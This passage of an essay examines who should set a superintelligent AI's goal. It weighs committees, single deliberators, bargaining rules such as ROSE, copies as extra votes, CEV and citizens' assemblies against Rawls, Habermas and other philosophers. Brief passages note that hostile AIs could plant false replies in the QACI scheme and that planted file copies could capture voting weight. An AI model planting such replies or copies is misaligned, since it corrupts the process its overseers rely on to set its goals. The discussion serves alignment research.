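People can also gain by threatening harm they don't want to carry out. Cederborg has argued that in some forms of bargaining, whoever can threaten the most harm gains the most. To see why in a simplified case, suppose Ben decides what to do and Ana can only pay him.

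| What Ben does | Worth to Ben | Worth to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Pleases himself | 4 | 0 |
| Works on a joint project | 3 | 5 |
| Wrecks Ana's house | 0 | −20 |

The joint project has the highest total, 8, so they should choose it and divide that total with a payment. One well-known rule starts from what would happen in a fight, with each side trying to come out as far ahead of the other as possible. Ben would wreck the house, leaving himself with 0 and Ana with −20. The project's total is 28 higher, and the rule splits this gain equally, so Ben ends up with 14 and Ana with −6. If Ben could do 200 points' worth of damage instead of 20, he would end up with 104, so the rule gives him a reason to look for worse ways to hurt her.

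Leake and Persson consider using a bargaining rule called ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") for QACI. It comes from a researcher who writes under the name Diffractor. In this simple case, Ana has to offer Ben only the 4 he could get by doing what is best for himself. He earns 3 from the project, so she pays him 1 and keeps 4. The damage he could do to her house makes no difference, because he would gain nothing by doing it.

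When several people can act, ROSE calculates what each could gain by moving at their turn in every possible order, assuming that those who come later do what is best for themselves. It then averages the results over all the orders. Everyone gets at least as much as they could have secured alone.

ROSE gives less protection against someone who enjoys doing harm. If wrecking the house were worth 6 to Ben, Ana would have to ensure that he got 6, and she would keep only 2. But the amount she gives up depends on how much he would enjoy the harm, not on how much she would suffer, so a hostile person can't take everything merely because Hell is much worse than Heaven is good.

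That protection is clearest when people can pay one another in a common currency, but committee members may have nothing comparable to trade. Without a common currency, ROSE gives both sides in a two-person negotiation at least what they would expect from tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. Unlike a random dictator, the winner of this toss can't leave the other side worse off than if they had walked away. A hostile member therefore can't use the threat of Hell if walking away means that the AI does nothing, but he can if it means that the AI obeys a randomly chosen member.

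Some threats still work against ROSE. Ben might find an action that ruins every response Ana could make except giving in. He would gain from this, though never more than the best he could get without being paid. A negotiation may also have several ROSE solutions, and the members would have to bargain over which one to use. Scoring functions have no property and can't leave a negotiation, so the designers would have to define what each function could do on its own before they could apply ROSE. Leake and Persson suggest ROSE only as a possibility, and they had in mind hostile AIs that plant false replies rather than hostile committee members.

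For a small committee, the safest arrangement of those above is probably to require a large majority, such as nine of twelve, and have the AI do nothing if the members don't reach one. A lone hostile member then can't impose his wishes or block everyone else's. Four members can still force a deadlock, and nine can do what they like to the other three, so the designers would have to rely on choosing decent people, which is easier with twelve people than with eight billion.

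### Copies as extra votes

All of these rules require the designers to know how many votes there are. If committee members have unlimited computing power, one of five could make 999 copies of himself and hold 1,000 of the 1,004 votes. The others would have to copy themselves too, and the outcome would depend on who was most willing to do it. Under a unanimity rule, each copy would also have a veto.

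The designers can prevent this by attaching the votes to the pointers. Each of the five original people gets a fifth of the total weight, which their copies have to share. Copying then gains nobody influence, however different the copies become. But if Ana's copies have split into two equal camps after a thousand years apart, each camp has only a tenth of the weight, while Ben, who made no copies, still has his whole fifth. Members would therefore have a reason to avoid exploration that might lead their copies to disagree with each other.

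How much harm a split does depends on the decision rule. Newberry and Ord describe someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism but divides that confidence equally among ten varieties of it, and is 10% confident in egoism. If she follows the single theory she finds most likely, egoism wins by 10% to 9%. In a parliament, delegates for all ten varieties can vote for the same option and win easily. Ana's two camps could likewise vote together on whatever they still agreed about.

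QACI's formula gives more weight to locations that are easier to describe, so committee members could end up with unequal votes even if nobody copied their files. If each member had a separate file and the designers combined the results in the usual way, a member whose computer took one bit less to describe might count about twice as much as her colleagues. Anyone who reproduced a member's file elsewhere would also add a vote for whoever controlled that location. The designers would have to fix each member's total weight in advance, and even then a planted copy could take part of that weight.

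A parliament of copies has the same problem on a larger scale. One proposal mentioned in the LessWrong discussion of the parliamentary model would have different versions of one person vote and trade with one another. If 900 of a person's copies study one philosophical tradition and 100 study another, the first will probably win a simple vote. She could give each tradition equal weight instead, but she would then have to decide what counts as a separate tradition before her copies had learned anything about them.

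Copies of one person should deadlock less often. If they nearly always accept the same answers, a thousand of them will agree on a sound answer almost as often as a single copy would accept it, which is close to 90% of the time under the earlier assumption. But if the person is hostile, every voting rule from simple majority to unanimity will give her copies what they want.

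## Who may decide for everyone else

A surgeon may know better than her patient whether he needs an operation, but she still needs his permission to perform it. Similarly, a committee could be more likely than one person to find the right goal for an AI, yet the people affected might have no more reason to respect its right to choose that goal.

*Veil of Ignorance in Rawlsian Theory* traces this kind of right to the ideas that people may coerce others only for reasons those others could accept, and that people can create obligations for themselves by consenting. Together, these ideas suggest that political authority must come from the acts of the people who live under it. Almost nobody living under the AI would have done anything to authorize its goal, so the designers would need a substitute for people's consent.

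### Can one reasoner stand in for all?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life, so they can't tailor the principles to suit themselves.

People in this position all reason in the same way and find the same arguments convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996) therefore describes any one person's decision as a proxy for everyone's. This seems at first to be a strong argument for a single deliberator.

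But one person can represent everyone in Rawls's theory only because the veil of ignorance hides whatever makes her different from others. The designers of a value specification instead choose a particular person, often for her values, and their pointer to her includes all her convictions and attachments. She could try to reason as Rawls recommends, by asking what she would choose if she didn't know her religion or income. But nothing in the specification makes her do this, and she may mistake some of her values for general facts.

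The veil would also leave many of the AI's questions unanswered. Rawls's parties choose principles for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and its system of property. What to do with uninhabited galaxies depends partly on what makes a life or a world good, and the parties don't know their own views about that behind the veil. A deliberator behind it would have to leave most such questions to the people outside.

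A thousand copies of one person may be as unanimous as Rawls's parties, but because they share the same particular values, not because they have set them aside. The members of a varied committee could each reason behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, but then one of them would be enough, except that several can catch one another's mistakes. If they don't reason this way, they know what they want and can bargain for it.

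Rawls denied that bargaining makes a result fair. In an example he discussed, Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and they have to divide up the evenings. Matthew would rather have both play at once than have silence, while Luke prefers silence, so Matthew has the stronger threat. One theory of bargaining therefore awards him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Matthew's tolerance of noise doesn't seem a good reason to give him more time. A committee's agreement could be unfair in the same way, even if every member signed it willingly.

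### Hampton and Habermas

In *Contracts and Choices* (1980), the philosopher Jean Hampton concluded that no contractual agreement takes place behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, and that none should. If everyone must reach the same conclusion, nobody has to give anything up to get others to agree. A description of one chooser and her circumstances is enough to determine the result.

If the best-known modern social contract comes down to one person's choice, the number of choosers can't be what justifies the result. This gives some support to using a single deliberator. But it also means that a parliament of copies gains no authority from its size, since a goal approved by a thousand copies of one person has been approved by only one person.

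A committee of different people can reach a real agreement, but only its members are parties to it. Five neighbours can all agree to sell a sixth neighbour's house, but they still have no right to sell it.

Rawls still described the choice as an agreement, whereas earlier philosophers, including David Hume, had imagined the judgement of a single impartial spectator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls wanted principles that free and equal people could justify to one another despite having different religions and no shared authority to consult. He also thought that impartial, reasonable and altruistic people could still disagree about religion and morality. If he was right, a lone deliberator can't assume that everyone else would agree with her after enough reflection.

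The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who began a published debate with Rawls in 1995, objected that justification requires actual dialogue among the people affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes his ideal as inclusive, critical discussion, free of social and economic pressure, in which people treat one another as equals. Habermas (1998) wrote that moral commands lose their religious and metaphysical foundation once people stop relying on a God's-eye view. If nobody has such a view, a person who decides alone what everyone could accept may be wrong about the others, and they have no chance to correct her.

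By this standard, a group of copies of one person does as badly as that person alone, since the copies can only exchange one person's views. Committee members have a real discussion, but they still have to guess what outsiders would say. If a committee of atheists decides what would satisfy a devout Muslim, she cannot tell them that they have misunderstood her faith.

CEV comes closer because it extrapolates everyone, including how they would influence one another, but the discussion is still imaginary. If the AI wrongly predicts that the Muslim woman would drop an objection, she cannot correct it. Christiano's 2021 revision is better in this respect because its delegates live in the real world, where anybody can argue with them, although they don't have to listen.

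### Can an imagined agreement bind anyone?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to all hypothetical contracts. Even if a better-informed and more impartial version of you would have agreed to some principle, it is hard to see why this would bind you, especially if you yourself would have refused when asked. A neighbour can't take your car just because you would have sold it to him last month if you had known about the faulty gearbox.

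Defenders of Rawls reply that the imagined agreement is meant to help people discover what they already have reason to accept, not to create obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a general model in which imagined choosers adopt a rule under specified conditions. Their choice gives real people a reason to follow the rule only to the extent that they share, or could share, the choosers' reasons for adopting it.

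In a value specification, imagined deliberators choose for everyone else, who are real people. The designers would have to ask whether an outsider who heard the deliberators' reasons could accept those reasons as her own. A single thoughtful person might pass this test while a committee of five failed it. If the model is right, adding deliberators helps only when it makes the conclusion easier for outsiders to accept.

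This reply answers Dworkin, but it brings back something close to the question of accuracy. If imagined deliberation does no more than reveal good reasons, the deliberators' right to decide depends almost entirely on whether they find those reasons. People can ignore a book by a philosopher who misidentifies their reasons, but an AI that acts on the same mistake may leave them no choice.

Rawls thought that the imagined agreement justified his principles only up to a point. Full justification also required real people to endorse the principles for their own reasons, and the complete argument had to be public. Making the argument public is difficult for a value specification because a hypothetical deliberation leaves no record. The AI could publish its best reconstruction of the deliberators' reasoning, but people might not understand it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted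 a similar gap in understanding, suggesting that utilitarianism might achieve its aims better if only an "enlightened few" understood it. Rawls thought this failed to respect everyone else as free and equal.

Nicholas Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, gives a stronger defence of imagined agreement. He calls actual agreement a "non-starter" as a basis for morality, because no real agreement has been inclusive, informed and rational enough. On his theory, an act is wrong if everyone would agree to a code forbidding it, supposing they were all perfectly rational in deliberation and had to find a common code to live by. His "everyone" includes at least every living person capable of deliberating.

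Southwood's theory allows a hypothetical discussion to settle moral questions only if everyone takes part in it. Five people can try to predict the result, but their own discussion can't take its place. Of the proposals for an AI's goal, CEV comes closest to this kind of discussion.

Idealizing people creates another problem, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy. Perfect deliberators would probably settle disagreements through long discussions that included everybody, and might adopt a rule requiring this. Real people often lack the time, and if they tried anyway, the loudest person might win. Similarly, if perfectly informed people would have no religious beliefs, they might see little need for freedom of religion, which matters a great deal in a world of believers.

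Southwood explores a solution that borrows from the philosopher Michael Smith. Suppose Alma is such a bad loser at squash that she can't shake a winning opponent's hand without punching her in the face. A perfectly rational Alma would shake hands, but she would advise the real Alma to walk away. The deliberators could likewise ask what they would advise for people as they are. QACI's opening question already takes this form, since it is about how to score the actions of an AI in the user's own world. A deliberator who had spent a million years among ideal colleagues might still give poor advice, because she would have forgotten what ordinary people are like.

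### Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that CEV has any moral authority, and he would feel no obligation to change his opinions if its conclusions differed from them. His reasons for including everyone concern how the designers ought to behave. He calls the designers "ordinary shmucks" and says they have done nothing to deserve a larger vote than anybody else.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a group of al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are honest enough to fear that they might be wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist programmer in the same position. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an if they told him to. They could persuade him only with advice that he would also want them to follow. So they would tell him to extrapolate people's wishes, as CEV does, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree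 to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky follows the same advice.

When someone wants the world handed to them personally, he applies the same rule and deletes their name from the advice before reading it. Rawls similarly required that principles of justice contain no proper names or "rigged definite descriptions". "Everyone is to serve Pericles' interests" fails this requirement because it names Pericles.

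A pointer such as "the person using the computer that holds this file" looks very much like a rigged description, because it picks out one individual as surely as her name would. Her supporters could answer that she only does the thinking, and that the AI can serve everyone. They could also appeal to a general principle, such as that the deliberator should be whoever is most likely to discover what people would want. Rawls accepts that a general principle can single out one individual. His example is John Locke's principle that a created person must obey their creator, which singles out God. But the designers would then have to show that their candidate really is the most suitable person in the world, and everyone should be suspicious of that claim because she is the designers' colleague.

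Another reason to include everyone is to avoid giving people something to fight over. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program a favourite figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that worked out the answer from the evidence. People who disagree about values might likewise accept a fair procedure before they know its result. If Alice wants the AI to follow her considered values instead of Bob's, she will struggle to persuade Carol, who has no reason to prefer either. Extrapolating everyone's values is the obvious option for all three to agree on.

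One commenter on Arbital doubted that there is an obvious way to weight people's preferences. Some people might propose equal weight for every living person, a rich person might prefer weights based on present influence, and others might want to include future generations or everyone who has ever lived. The commenter also pointed out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. If the aim is to prevent conflict, it would seem more natural to give each of them enough influence that they have no reason to oppose the project.

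That would bring back the trumpeter's advantage, since people would gain influence according to how much trouble they could cause. Arbital's choice of whom to include rests partly on this reasoning. It leaves out the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, partly because they can't complain. Yet it includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who can't withdraw their support either. Keeping the peace and being fair are both good aims, but they don't always require including the same people.

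Yudkowsky's remaining reason, that a collective decision is easier to correct, seems the strongest. If everyone's extrapolated wishes control the first stage, that stage can still give individuals control of their own lives or hand the remaining decisions to a few wise people. If the designers instead gave each individual permanent control at the start, nobody could later change the rules for how individuals affect one another.

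A single deliberator could also hand the decision back to humanity, as Leake expects a reasonable user to do. Everyone else would then have a say because she chose to give them one, and she would choose how to consult them, including how much each person's view counted.

### How much control may the designers keep?

Including everyone doesn't remove the designers' influence, because they still define what it means to extrapolate a person. They may also want to stop the AI if the result is terrible. Yudkowsky would allow them to switch it off but not to adjust its conclusions, and he would limit them to about three attempts at a definition. Choosing among three results gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

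By the same measure, designers who name one person out of eight billion as the deliberator have about 33 bits of freedom (log₂ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 32.9). This exaggerates their influence, because they can't foresee what each candidate would conclude. But they know a lot about their friends, and could easily choose somebody who shares their views on religion or population ethics. Having them hand-pick a committee instead doesn't by itself reduce their power, because there are even more possible committees than individuals.

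Arbital describes a more elaborate check for people who fear that most of humanity would endorse something monstrous:

1. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes would lead it to do.
2. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. They can approve the first result or reject it, but can't amend it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power.
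4. The contributors vote again. If they reject this result too, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors get a veto but can't write the goal. Arbital defends the third step by arguing that people who think it acceptable to disregard others can hardly complain when others disregard them. The argument for the veto is that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. Both arguments are reasonable, but the contributors would still have a power that nobody else gave them.

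The designers could combine this check with a small committee that deliberates and writes the goal. The AI would pursue that goal only if it predicted that humanity as a whole would not find the result intolerable. This would give people outside the committee some protection without requiring them to agree on every detail. But, like Cederborg's remedy, it would require the AI to make predictions about billions of people.

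### The case for a select few

In 2011, a writer on LessWrong argued for extrapolating the values of a small group of distinguished people instead of all humanity, and suggested the winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes. The writer thought the laureates were more likely than humanity in general to turn out kind after reflection, and that many people might accept them as a politically neutral choice.

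The proposal also had a practical side. Extrapolating everyone might require detailed data on seven billion brains, and some people would refuse to provide any. Forcing them would violate the wishes the procedure was meant to respect, but leaving them out would mean it no longer included everyone. If the first attempt failed, few people would be willing to go through the process again.

The writer gave little weight to the unfairness of excluding people, calling disenfranchisement "a drop in the ocean" compared with all the happiness and suffering that depend on the AI, and adding that the selected group might later decide to include everybody. The al-Qaeda example did not persuade the writer either. The writer would want terrorists to extrapolate all of humanity, but saw no contradiction in thinking that humanity is a better choice than a group of terrorists and that Nobel laureates are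 better still.

Several readers replied that great science is poor evidence of good character, and that CEV is already based on what people would want if they were cleverer. Another defended Yudkowsky's thought experiment, arguing that a programmer really is ignorant of some features of his own morality. This defence seems right. The terrorists would be just as confident in their choice of wise men as the designers are in theirs, so the designers' confidence doesn't show that they have chosen well.

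Yudkowsky had already considered a plan to look for the wisest people. He said that programmers who select leaders by their own definition of wisdom would be "taking over the world by proxy". The best people alive might also not be good enough, so the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and he asked why it should not then extrapolate everyone.

One of the readers took the opposite view and saw no reason, apart from politics, for the creators to extrapolate anyone but themselves. The reader argued that the result would by definition be best by the creators' own standards, and that if they care about other people, their extrapolated wishes will already include those people's welfare. Arbital uses a similar argument to leave out mammals, but says that humans who are left out may reasonably object to relying on the creators' kindness, and can withdraw their support.

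The practical objection is harder to dismiss, at least for formal specifications. Nobody could write eight billion pointers, or arrange for eight billion people to find a file on their computers in the same week. One reader suggested choosing a smaller group by lottery. Another pointed out that a capable AI could choose to study a sample if that was the best way to estimate what everyone wanted. The sample would then have no authority of its own. The AI could consult more people if the first few seemed unrepresentative, whereas a committee named in the specification would have the last word even if it turned out to be unrepresentative.

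### Members chosen by lot

A lottery gives everyone the same chance of taking part. For a committee of twelve drawn from eight billion people, that chance is about one in 670 million. No one has to be rich or know the designers to be chosen, and the designers can't favour their friends. But a lottery for a single deliberator also gives everyone an equal chance, so if equal chances were enough, one random person would have as much right to decide as a committee of twelve.

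A larger group is better because it is more likely to include people like those outside it. If a tenth of humanity holds some moral outlook, a randomly chosen committee of 12 would include no one who holds it about 28% of the time. A randomly chosen group of 99 would miss it only about once in 34,000 draws, but would still miss an outlook held by 1% of humanity more than a third of the time.

Several governments have set up citizens' assemblies of about this size. Ireland chose 99 people, broadly representative of the adult population, to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of them voted to allow abortion for any reason, and 66% of voters chose to remove the ban in a referendum the next year. In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia, chosen mostly by lot, voted almost unanimously to recommend a new voting system. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in a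 2005 referendum, just short of the 60% it needed, but only 39% did in a second referendum in 2009.

The Irish result doesn't prove that voters deferred to the assembly, because its members may have had much the same opinions as the country. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care by large majorities. Another citizens' assembly had recommended changes in both areas, though the government had altered the wording. People outside an assembly evidently don't always accept what follows from its work.

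All three proposals went to a public vote, so the assemblies could only recommend. A committee in a value specification has much more power, since the AI acts on its conclusion without asking anybody else. Citizens' assemblies are therefore good evidence that ordinary people can do this kind of work, but weak evidence that others would accept their decisions as final.

A small committee might claim instead to act as trustees. Rawls sometimes described his parties this way, as people who do the best they can for those they represent. The comparison suits a deliberating body whose extrapolation base is wider than its membership. But beneficiaries can normally take a bad trustee to court, whereas people outside the committee can't remove a hypothetical member and may not even be able to find out what she would decide.

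The designers could give outsiders some of this control before they start the AI by publishing the specification, letting people object to proposed members, and holding a vote on whether to use the specification. As in any election, those who lost the vote would not have consented, but they would have had a chance to persuade the others. This would also address part of Habermas's objection, because people would actually discuss the specification, even though the later deliberation would be imaginary.

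### Power in one person's hands

If a single deliberator is named, anyone who learns her identity before the AI starts could bribe or threaten her, or try to convert her to a cause. Rival groups would also have a strong motive to replace her with one of their own members. A committee spreads this risk, and a lottery held at the last moment leaves little time to influence the person chosen.

Although the person chosen to deliberate gives no orders herself, and her hypothetical self could write a goal that gives her nothing, her conclusions could affect everyone for as long as the AI operates, without any of the limits that rulers normally face. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. An AI that reliably pursued one person's goal could do without them, as Shulman's rulers could with their armies of loyal copies.

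This is a reason to avoid giving one person sole control even if her values are probably good. Habryka, who is less worried than most about one person's considered values, also wants broad representation. Naming one person also sets a bad precedent, because a laboratory that claims the right to name someone it trusts would have little basis for objecting when a government with the same technology names its president.

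A committee only partly avoids this problem. A specification can point separately to five employees of one company, and they can still serve the same interests. A committee would offer real protection only if its members were chosen by different people or at random, and the designers could not replace members who disagreed with them.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, question whether anyone should look for a single goal. They think societies hold together despite lasting disagreement because they have ways of resolving conflicts. They criticize the idea, which they associate partly with Yudkowsky, that people's disagreements come from misunderstanding and that everyone's better self would endorse the same objective. They also think that trying to align everyone may mean one group imposes its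 values on the rest.

This criticism applies to a committee as much as to one person, and it applies to CEV if people's extrapolated wishes diverge more than Yudkowsky hopes. It has less force against deliberators who keep courts, elections and other ways of settling disputes open to everyone. They would still have to decide what the AI should do when those institutions failed, or when a majority used them to oppress someone. Anyone who writes an AI's goal has to make some of these decisions for other people, but deliberators can choose to make fewer of them.
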